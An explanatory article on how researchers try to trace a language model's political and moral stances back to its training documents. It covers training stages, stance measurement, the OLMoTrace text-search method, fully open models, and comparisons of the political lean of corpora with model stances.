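# Tracing a Language Model's Opinions to Its Training Documents

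## What it means to trace an opinion to a document

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude builds its replies by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. On contested questions, such as how much immigration a country should allow or whether intensive animal farming is acceptable, many models fairly regularly favour one side. Researchers call this position, measured over many wordings and repeated answers, the model's stance.

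Training data attribution covers any method of scoring training documents by how much they contributed to something a model does, such as expressing an opinion. Where a model's opinions come from matters in practice because voters may consult chatbots. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of people eligible to vote in the UK may have done so when deciding how to vote. There is fairly strong evidence that the overall mix of training text shapes a model's stances, but much weaker evidence tying a stance to particular documents, and writers on the subject often conflate the two claims.

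### How developers make a model

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage starts from a saved copy, or checkpoint, of the model that the previous stage produced.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, start out random. A training program feeds the model a passage, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that really came next more likely. It repeats this over the whole corpus, the collection of training documents. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its training data. Nobody grades opinions at this stage, so the model is trained to predict a column calling for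 closed borders in the same way as one calling for open borders.

A pretraining document is usually a web page, a scientific paper or a file of code, but it need not have a human author. Four of the six models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) share a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic, meaning software generated them. Tracing a stance to a synthetic document leaves open where the model that wrote the document got that stance.

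Many developers then continue the same prediction training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3), a step they call midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If asked whether immigration should be restricted, it may write another survey question instead of an answer.

In post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, "document" means something different. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a document is a question paired with the answer the model should give, such as a query about asylum rules with a careful reply. The model still learns by predicting the next token. In preference optimization, for which direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method, a document is a question with a better answer and a worse one, and training raises the probability of the better answer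 relative to the other. Two answers about a border wall can therefore teach the model a lean solely through which one is marked as better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating text. A checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers supply tasks and a way of scoring, and a search through that material might find nothing resembling the finished model's replies. This stage probably has little effect on the political stances of the chat version of Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues left the model's reinforcement learning data out of their analysis because it consists mainly of mathematics and code.

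The order of the post-training stages varies. Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, whereas the K2 Team put its largest model through reinforcement learning first and finished with SFT. Training stages also differ greatly in size. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.08 billion pretraining documents, 81 million from midtraining and 1.7 million from all of post-training. Post-training documents are a tiny share of the total, but they affect how the model answers people far more directly.

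### What counts as a model's opinion

A chatbot asked twice, in the same words, whether immigration should be restricted may give opposite answers, because it draws each token at random. Out of 100 replies, for example, 60 might favour restriction, 25 oppose it and 15 decline to choose. The model's opinion is the whole distribution of possible replies, and each reply is a sample from it.

Ceron and colleagues define a stance as consistency in supporting or opposing a policy issue, and they put a number on it. They collect the statements that bear on a policy and score the model's response to each, *r*, from −1 (disagrees) to 1 (agrees). A second number, *a*, is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The stance is the average of the products over *n* statements:

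stance = (*a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*r*ₙ) / *n*

If the policy is restricting migration, agreement that the country should admit more refugees counts as −1. A result near 1 or −1 means that the model holds one position consistently. A result near 0 can mean either that the model gives a middling answer every time or that it in effect picks a side at random, and the average doesn't distinguish the two. This problem arises with the smallest models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which land near the centre of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The study treats this as a sign of too little signal, not of centrism.

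A researcher can average over random draws, but the effect of wording is harder to deal with. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions on ten political topics. The questions in each pair concerned the same policy but used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved toward the side that uses the term, and the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable parameters and in 4.2% for closed commercial models.

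Loaded premises had a larger effect, producing a gap of 1.14 points across all topics. A question about immigration, for example, might open with pressure on public services or with contributions to economic growth. Part of the gap may reflect agreement with the premise rather than a different view of the policy, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. Immigration was the topic least sensitive to a change of terms, with a gap of 0.28 points compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza.

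This kind of sensitivity can produce findings that disappear when the questions are reworded. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5's economic score on the Political Compass shifted by 2.125 points between languages. With a paraphrased questionnaire, the shift was −0.031, although differences between languages persisted overall.

Models can still have stances. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against real motions. Rewording the prompt sometimes flipped the votes of smaller models, but larger models' votes were highly stable, and the broad ideological pattern held in every version. On some issues, models' positions hardly change at all. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), no model changed its initial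 position on the blockade of Qatar when the question was asked in any of four other ways.

The usual remedy is to ask many times in many ways. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries and used each in six versions, including a negation and an inverted form to detect models that agree with whatever they read. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 answers per combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

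Another approach offers the model two prepared answers and makes it pick one, or compares the probabilities it gives to each. Researchers then don't have to classify free text, and they get a single number, which is convenient for attribution methods. Because models may favour an option for its position, researchers also swap the order. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, used this method with five models, swapping the order and repeating each question 20 times. The models chose between countries on traits such as "better vibes", either with no context or while writing something like a news article or a Reddit post. Even with these controls, their choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between two contexts.

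Asking a model for a piece of writing is a poor way to find out its opinions. A model that writes an essay against immigration when asked mostly shows that it follows instructions, as *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) points out.

### What "it came from that document" can mean

Suppose a model leans toward restricting immigration across many wordings of the question and many sampled answers, and someone says it got this view from a certain newspaper column. That could mean three things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

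A trace may be a *textual match*, meaning that the document contains words like the model's. Anyone with the corpus and a search tool can check this. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support an output, from contributive sources, which are training sources that strongly influenced the model to produce it. A corroborative source need not be in the training data.

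A claim that an opinion came from a document may rest on a correlation between what a corpus contains and how models trained on it answer. Ceron and colleagues found such a correlation across eight policy issues, averaging 0.88, but they describe it as associative, not causal. The correlation also applies to whole collections of text, so it does not identify any particular document.

Most people, though, mean a *counterfactual effect*: without the column, the model would answer differently.

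Evidence can establish a textual match even when the counterfactual claim is false. Suppose the model's reply includes the phrase "puts pressure on public services" and a search finds the same words in the column. The developers then delete the column and retrain the model from scratch, and 60 of 100 replies still favour restriction, as they did before. The phrase is common, and the model learned it from hundreds of other pages. The search would return the column even if it argued the opposite ("critics claim that immigration puts pressure on public services, but the figures show otherwise").

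Retraining is only imagined here because it costs too much to do for one column, but real searches have the same limit. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and its full training data, and they warn against reading the matches as causes. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used it on an OLMo model's answers to moral dilemmas. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched training text, mostly in the reasoning and seldom in the final decision, so the matches do not explain the verdict. Even a method that ranks candidate sources by more than shared words may offer only supporting evidence. *DataDignity* (2026) presents its rankings as an aid for human reviewers, not as proof of cause.

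The counterfactual claim itself needs care. Write *f*(*D*) for a model's stance score on immigration after training on corpus *D*, averaged over several training runs because chance affects each one. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three changes to the data:

- Removing document *d* changes the stance by *f*(*D* without *d*) − *f*(*D*).
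- Reweighting asks how steeply *f* rises or falls as *d* counts for slightly more than one copy. Influence functions estimate this slope.
- Replacing the mixture with another corpus *D*′ changes the stance by *f*(*D*′) − *f*(*D*).

An estimate of one of these quantities does not support conclusions about another. Even if a small change in the column's training weight would shift the model's opinion sharply, a developer cannot infer how the opinion would change if the corpus had half as much political journalism.

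It also matters that *f* measures a stance. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, traced the influence of Wikipedia edits about animal welfare on how well a model predicts text about the subject. They note that this is not the same as what a chatbot tells people.

### Why an opinion is harder to trace than a fact

Most of what researchers know about tracing comes from work on facts, which are easier to trace than opinions. A question about someone's birthplace has a right answer, and few passages state it. In one set of facts used in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), an average of 2.5 sentences out of 19.6 million stated each fact, so it is easy to check whether a method has found those sentences.

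The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect a model's answers. Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web passages for the sources of a model's factual answers. They used BM25, a standard keyword-search score, and their own method, TrackStar, which compares the parameter changes that would come from training on a passage and on an answer. They then trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but its passages raised the probability of the right answer by 0.83% on average, against 2.11% for TrackStar's. For a question about one man's native language, TrackStar's top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam.

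Tracing an opinion can't be checked this way, because no sentence in the corpus is the right answer to whether immigration should be restricted. Thousands of documents bear on the question, from election manifestos to arguments in video comments. A stance is also less definite than a fact, because it summarises many replies that may use different arguments and have different sources.

Attribution is also harder when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible, and varied the number of documents per fact. An attribution method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the responsible documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that resembled the question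 but had no bearing on the answer reduced TRAK's recovery to almost zero. Scoring only the most relevant tokens in each document reversed much of the loss. Keyword search did well throughout because each invented fact had distinctive terms, but it loses that advantage on immigration, where both sides use the same words.

Repetition also shrinks the effect of any single document. If 5,000 columns make the same case for restriction, deleting one would probably change the stance by less than the ordinary difference between two training runs, while deleting all 5,000 might change it a lot. Matlin and colleagues note that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the group. Unlike a birthplace, an opinion also has many documents supporting the opposite view. A batch of political journalism that contains both sides can appear to have no influence because two large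 influences cancel.

The closest measured comparison is toxic language, which, like opinions, has sources throughout a corpus. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) ranked training documents by their influence on a small model's toxic output. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by a third but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. Keeping the documents but suppressing selected tokens during training cut toxicity four- to tenfold. Whole documents were the wrong unit to trace because much of the influence came from short stretches of text, some of them inside otherwise harmless documents.

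## Fully open models and searching their training text

Coalson and colleagues could rank training documents by their influence on toxic output only because they had the documents. Most language models' training documents are available only to their developers, so research on tracing relies on a small group of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code along with the final parameters.

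### What a researcher needs

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Pythia* that outsiders can study how training shapes a family of models only if the training text is public, every model reads it in the same order, and researchers can match each checkpoint with the exact text the model had read by then. No existing family met all these conditions, so they trained one that did. The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and one on a copy without near-duplicates.

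Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, including one from before training, one after every 1,000 training steps and ten more from the first 512 steps. It also provides a script that retrieves the text used at any training step. If a Pythia model's answer to a question about border controls changes between two neighbouring checkpoints, a researcher can list all the text it was trained on in between. For most of the run, that is still about 2.1 billion tokens, so the checkpoints narrow the search but don't identify the documents responsible.

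A published corpus can differ from the text a model trained on. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens, but each Pythia model trained on only 300 billion, so the standard models may not have trained on some of its documents. Ettinger and colleagues published two versions of the Olmo 3 pretraining data for a similar reason. One is the pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text that they could draw on. The other is Dolma 3 Mix, the roughly 6 trillion tokens they used, named after the Dolma corpus behind the first OLMo models. A search of the pool may therefore return a newspaper column that the model never trained on.

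With the training code, a researcher can directly test the counterfactual effect of certain documents by repeating a run without them. This is expensive for large models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that computing for Olmo 3 32B would cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. The test is practical with small models. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), pretraining the smallest model in Ai2's newest family takes about a day on one eight-processor machine.

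Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. A model that guesses on exam questions may well guess on policy questions too, in which case it has no stance to trace. Olmicro and Pythia both consist of base models, so researchers can't use either family to study what post-training does to a chatbot's answers.

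To trace an opinion to post-training, a researcher needs the post-training data and a checkpoint from each stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, compared with 23.7 terabytes for pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints for four sizes of OLMo 2 from before post-training, after SFT and after DPO, so a researcher can ask each one the same question about asylum and see where the answer changes.

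### Which models qualify

The table lists the main releases by date. Falcon and Nemotron fall short of full openness, but people often mention them alongside the others.

| Models and developer | Released | Parameters | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Training text in its original order, code, 154 checkpoints per model |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2023 | 7, 40 and 180 billion | Parameters and an extract of the web corpus |
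| OLMo and OLMo 2 (Ai2) | 2024–2025 | 1 to 32 billion | Training data, code, checkpoints |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | July 2025 | 3 billion | Data mixture, post-training data, code, checkpoints |
| Marin (Stanford) | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | Training data, code, checkpoints |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | September 2025; version 1.5, October 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | Training datasets, code, checkpoints |
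| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Exact data mixes and larger pools, code, checkpoints from every stage |
| K2-V2 (Institute of Foundation Models) | 2025 | 70 billion | Pretraining and post-training data |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | December 2025–2026 | 561 billion (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | Parameters; for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a full account of the mix and part of the data |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | September 2026 | 16 billion, with 2.8 billion active per token | Data mixtures, code, checkpoints from every stage |
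| Olmicro (Ai2) | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Training data, code, 1,707 checkpoints |

Developers reported the sizes and contents of the newer releases in sources including *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). The *Openness Index*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, rates how much developers disclose. It gives the Olmo, Apertus and K2 models full marks for access to data, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL one mark less.

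When developers release only part of a model's training text, a phrase missing from that part may still be in the rest. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, for example, published about 600 billion of the roughly 5 trillion tokens in Falcon's web corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a smaller gap in Soofi S, whose developers will release an exact account of every source but cannot share one commercially licensed corpus, from Genios. Genios is a German press and business database, and newspapers are an obvious place to look for the source of a political opinion.

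Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, withhold much more. Anyone can download Llama's parameters, question the model thousands of times and train it further, but Meta does not publish the training documents, their proportions, the order in which they were used or the intermediate checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades releases on how much their developers disclose, lists very little of Llama as open beyond the weights. Some developers also withhold the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so researchers cannot compare its opinions before and after post-training.

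Ai2 made Tülu 3 by post-training a Llama base model on public data. A researcher can read every example used to teach Tülu 3 how to answer, but not Llama's pretraining text.

A model can be called "open source" even if researchers cannot get its training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which many developers cite, accepts training data that developers document but cannot share, while stricter European proposals would require every token to be redistributable. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully study a model without its training data or procedures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Initiative's definition requires.

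### How far they are from the strongest models

Fully open models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, although nobody seems to have measured the full gap on one current scale. Mozilla estimates that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones such as Anthropic's Claude by about four months. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts that lag at two to five months, citing a report from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

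Fully open models still trail their open-weight peers, according to Xu and colleagues, who built one. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 lead Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z AI. None of them is fully open. Artificial Analysis' openness ranking shows no score on its current intelligence index for any of the fourteen models that share all their data.

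In an older comparison, from late 2025, Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 Think 32B against Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released that spring. Olmo scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%) and lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). At equal size, the best fully open model roughly matched an open-weight model about half a year older. The strongest open-weight models are also much larger. The largest model that Chinese laboratories released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻, while the largest models in the table with complete data have 70 billion.

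A researcher who traces a stance in Olmo 3 learns how a model of that kind can acquire it. A commercial chatbot may hold the same stance for other reasons, because it is larger and its developer trained it on different, unpublished text.

### Counting what a corpus contains

The simplest way to study a public corpus is to count what it contains. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) built tools that count and search text across tens of terabytes, and applied them to ten corpora, including the Pile. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates.

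With such tools a researcher can count how many pages contain "illegal immigrants" and how many contain "undocumented migrants", or how many came from a particular newspaper's website. Duplicates distort the totals, since a column that appears on a hundred websites is counted a hundred times. The counts also don't distinguish pages that use a phrase in earnest from pages that object to it.

How often a term occurs in the training text is also only loosely related to a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues compared how often the terms in a task occur in the Pile with how accurately the Pythia models performed it. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation appeared only after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through training, and in smaller models it was largely absent. All the models were trained on the same text, so nobody could have worked out from a raw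 count how much the text affected a particular model.

### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

To count a phrase, a researcher must first think of it, whereas OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer. For OLMo 2 32B, OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

Its speed comes from sorting the corpus in advance. Take a corpus of seven words: "taxes fund schools and taxes fund roads". A program lists the text that begins at each word and runs to the end, and puts the seven entries in alphabetical order. The two entries that begin with "taxes fund" are now neighbours:

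- and taxes fund roads
- fund roads
- fund schools and taxes fund roads
- roads
- schools and taxes fund roads
- taxes fund roads
- taxes fund schools and taxes fund roads

Infini-gram, the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, stores a suffix array of the whole training set on disk. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, infini-gram checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry, then repeats this with the remaining half. For 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 halvings. Entries that begin with the phrase are next to each other, and their number is the phrase's count in the corpus.

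The program can use the same list to find the longest match without trying every length. Suppose an answer contains "taxes fund hospitals". The program finds where that text would go in the list, just before "taxes fund roads". One of the two neighbouring entries must share the most opening words with it, so the program needs only one lookup to find that the longest match is "taxes fund". OLMoTrace does this in parallel from every position in the answer.

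Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. *Find the matching spans.* A span must occur word for word in the training data, must not run past the end of a sentence or line, and must not begin or end partway through a word. If one matching span lies inside another, the program keeps the longer one.
2. *Keep the unusual ones.* The program multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻¹⁰, and three one-in-a-million tokens give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter span ranks as more unusual. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens in the answer. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents these led to were less relevant.
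3. *Fetch the documents.* For each span, the program retrieves up to ten passages that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. *Merge.* It joins overlapping spans, and joins passages that come from the same document.
5. *Rank.* It orders the documents by their BM25 score, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the search query.

In its usual form, BM25 adds up a contribution from each word *w* in the query:

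score(*d*) = Σ IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length of *d* / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times *w* occurs in document *d*, IDF(*w*) is larger for words that few documents contain, and *k* and *b* are constants that limit the effect of repetition and correct for document length. OLMoTrace computes IDF only over the documents it has retrieved, so a high score means a document fits the conversation better than the other retrieved documents.

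Ai2's public demonstration site highlights the matching spans in the model's answer and shows a panel of documents beside it, each with an 80-token extract around the match. Stronger colours mark higher BM25 scores. The user can click on a span to see its documents, open a 500-token extract and, for most pretraining documents, find the original page's web address. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can check the pages that contain those words.

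Liu and colleagues used 98 conversations to test how relevant the documents were. An expert scored each document from 0 to 3, and the top document averaged 1.90. After further tuning, GPT-4o replaced the expert as judge, and the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the same topic as the answer, but nobody tested whether removing a document from the training data would change the answer.

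### Moral judgements traced with OLMoTrace

*One Model, Many Morals*, by Farid and colleagues, comes closest to a large test of text search on opinions. They gave OLMo 2 32B dilemmas from four collections, asked it to reason step by step and say whether an action was permissible, and traced 26,382 of its English answers. More than 90% of the documents they retrieved came from one large web crawl, DCLM.

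They also sorted the retrieved documents by training stage. Those shares mean little until they stand beside the size of each stage, which follows from Liu and colleagues' counts for the same model:

| Stage | Share of training documents | Share of training tokens | Share of documents retrieved for English answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
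| Post-training | 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.8% |

A random sample of the corpus would have had roughly the same pretraining share, so the 96.4% is not evidence that moral views come from pretraining. Post-training documents, however, turned up about 50 times as often as they would have in a random sample.

Farid and colleagues suggest that the larger shares from later stages in other languages, especially Russian, may reflect how the model expresses its reasoning and be little evidence of where it got its moral knowledge. Later-stage data contain instructions and step-by-step explanations that look like the model's own answers, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that post-training taught the model its moral judgements. Some of the matched text was plainly formatting, such as "Step 1:" or the field names of the structured reply that the researchers had asked for.

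The retrieval method could also miss post-training documents. If a phrase occurs 10,000 times on the web and 50 times in post-training data, OLMoTrace would pick ten of those passages at random and show a post-training passage only about once in 20 searches. This affects a minority of spans, because most occur ten times or fewer.

The most frequently retrieved page is a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, with 10,923 matches, followed by an online debate about utilitarianism with 10,278. A post on a pastor's blog comparing abortion with the Holocaust has 8,159 matches, and so does the blog's archive page for the same month, presumably because both contain the same text. Farid and colleagues treat the pages only as recurring lexical matches and state that no match establishes that a document caused a judgement. The list therefore doesn't prove that OLMo learned its ethics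 from a pastor, though a reader could easily misinterpret it that way.

Their own conclusion, that the model abstracts from its training text rather than reproducing it, also needs care because it rests largely on the 3.1% overlap between the English answers and the training text. That figure is better read as a minimum, since their search, like Liu and colleagues', returned at most one span for every 20 tokens and left out any further matches. The location of the matched tokens is more informative. Only about 1% were in the decision itself, compared with 86% in the reasoning and 12% in the explanation. Correct and incorrect judgements had almost the same overlap.

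### Why shared wording settles neither question

A document can match a model's answer without having affected its stance. Some of the spans that Farid and colleagues matched were phrases the model had repeated from the question. If a researcher asks whether "uncontrolled mass migration" harms a country and the answer uses the phrase, OLMoTrace may find it on hundreds of websites, even though it came from the researcher. Preference data pair a better answer with a worse one, and if a model's words match the worse answer, training on that pair actually made those words less likely.

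A document can also shape a model's stance without leaving a text match. Training on five hundred columns that each argue differently for lower immigration could give a model that conclusion without it repeating a sentence from any of them. The Swiss developers of Apertus trained it in a way that suppresses word-for-word memorisation, so a search would probably find fewer long matches in its answers, but there is no reason to think its training documents had less effect on its views.

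Many tests of opinion make a model pick one of two prepared answers, so its reply may be a single letter. OLMoTrace examines only one reply at a time, and a single letter gives it almost nothing to search for.

Liu and colleagues chose word-for-word matching partly on the working assumption that training text which overlaps with an answer is likely to have influenced it. The experiment by Chang and colleagues on factual questions gives reason to doubt this, because the passages keyword search found were less influential than those TrackStar found. Nobody has run the equivalent test on opinions with OLMoTrace, and the assumption looks weaker for opinions because opposing sides share so much vocabulary.

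Text search is more reliable for questions about the corpus itself, such as whether it contains a particular article, how many copies there are, and which training stage they belong to. If a column is missing from all of the model's training text, the model did not learn from it directly. It may still have learned from it indirectly, through synthetic text generated by a model that was trained on it.

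## Comparing the political content of training data with model stances

Text search looks for passages that resemble one model reply. A researcher can also measure which way the documents in a corpus lean on an issue and compare the result with the stance of a model trained on them. Ceron and colleagues did this for each stage from pretraining to preference optimization. The first version of their study covered OLMo 2, and the newest covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

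### Labelling a sample of the corpus

Labelling 100,000 documents with a language model took about 24 hours on one processor, so Ceron and colleagues worked with random samples. For OLMo 2 they used reservoir sampling, which gives every document an equal chance of selection in a single pass through a corpus. To draw 200,000 documents, the program keeps the first 200,000 it reads. It then accepts the *i*-th document with probability 200,000/*i*, and each accepted document replaces a random one already in the sample. The samples excluded code and non-English text.

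Sampling error is small at this scale, and labelling errors matter far more. The 300,000 documents drawn from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus included 4,644 right-leaning ones, and another random draw would probably give a number within 3% of that.

In the newest version, Qwen3.5 27B from Alibaba and Gemma 4 31B from Google each labeled every document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covered both balanced political writing and nonpolitical text. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one labeled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

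Ceron and colleagues tested both labelling models, Qwen and Gemma, on 2,923 news articles that experts had already rated by political lean. The experts agreed with 86% of Qwen's left labels, but Qwen identified only 51% of the articles they had rated as left. For right-leaning articles, the figures were 81% and 73%. Gemma's results were similar, so both models missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones. If they make the same mistakes on web pages, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the corpora is about 1.4 times the ratio calculated from the labels.

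False positives are harder to correct for. Qwen wrongly assigned a political lean to 10% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be lower for web pages, since most have nothing to do with politics, but neutral pages make up about 95% of a pretraining corpus. If the labellers wrongly gave a lean to just 2% of them, about a third of the documents counted as political would be neutral.

### What the samples contain

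About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining corpora, 6.3 to one in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.5 to one in its preference data. The first version, which used a Llama model as the labeller, had ratios of 2.8 to one for OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and almost 12 to one for its SFT data. The second version used a different labeller and different data, so the direction of the imbalance seems more certain than its size.

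The ratios are based on document counts, but a model learns from tokens, so a long report affects training more than a short post. The counts also don't show which answer in each preference pair was rated higher.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance using web addresses. They used the expert ratings to class 74 news outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Pages from the left-leaning outlets made up 1.34% of RefinedWeb, the web part of Falcon 2's training text, compared with 0.22% for the right-leaning outlets. Across the corpora, 80% to 86% of the pages that matched a listed outlet came from the left-leaning group.

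This is weaker support than it appears, because 79% of the outlets on the list were left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on every listed outlet would give nearly the same result. A list of news outlets also misses blogs, which supply a larger share of right-leaning documents than of left-leaning ones. In the first version, blogs among the 25 most common sources supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and 12% of the left-leaning ones. Major news outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones.

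In the same analysis, *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest news sources of left-leaning text. Right-leaning text came less from established papers such as *The Telegraph* than from online communities such as Free Republic. Developers had filtered the smaller midtraining corpus more strictly for quality, and its right-leaning documents came almost entirely from blogs and from sites such as Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. Quality filtering can therefore change which kind of conservative writing a model is trained on, even if nobody designed the filter with politics in mind.

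### Positions on eight policies

A left or right label is too coarse to compare with a stance on immigration, so a language model also judged whether each document supported or opposed each of eight policies. Two candidate models, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.4-mini, were right in 77% to 78% of the labels they gave, on average, and found 84% to 88% of the cases that human annotators had marked. Both did worst on law and order. These error rates are rough because only 26 to 68 of the 200 test documents took a side on each policy.

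If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

corpus stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

For example, the Pile sample contained 459 documents in favour of restricting migration and 533 against, which gives −74/992, or −0.07. The table applies the formula to the counts that Ceron and colleagues published for OLMo 2's data, RefinedWeb and the Pile. Supporting the policy counts as left-leaning in the first four rows and right-leaning in the last four.

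| Policy | OLMo 2 pretraining | RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | The Pile (Pythia) | OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
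| Liberal economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

The SFT column is the most one-sided on most policies, but it is based on few documents. Only 104 documents in the SFT sample took a side on migration, compared with 1,001 in the pretraining sample. OLMo 3 shows a similar pattern. Its SFT data lean significantly more strongly than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, including migration, and its preference data do so on three.

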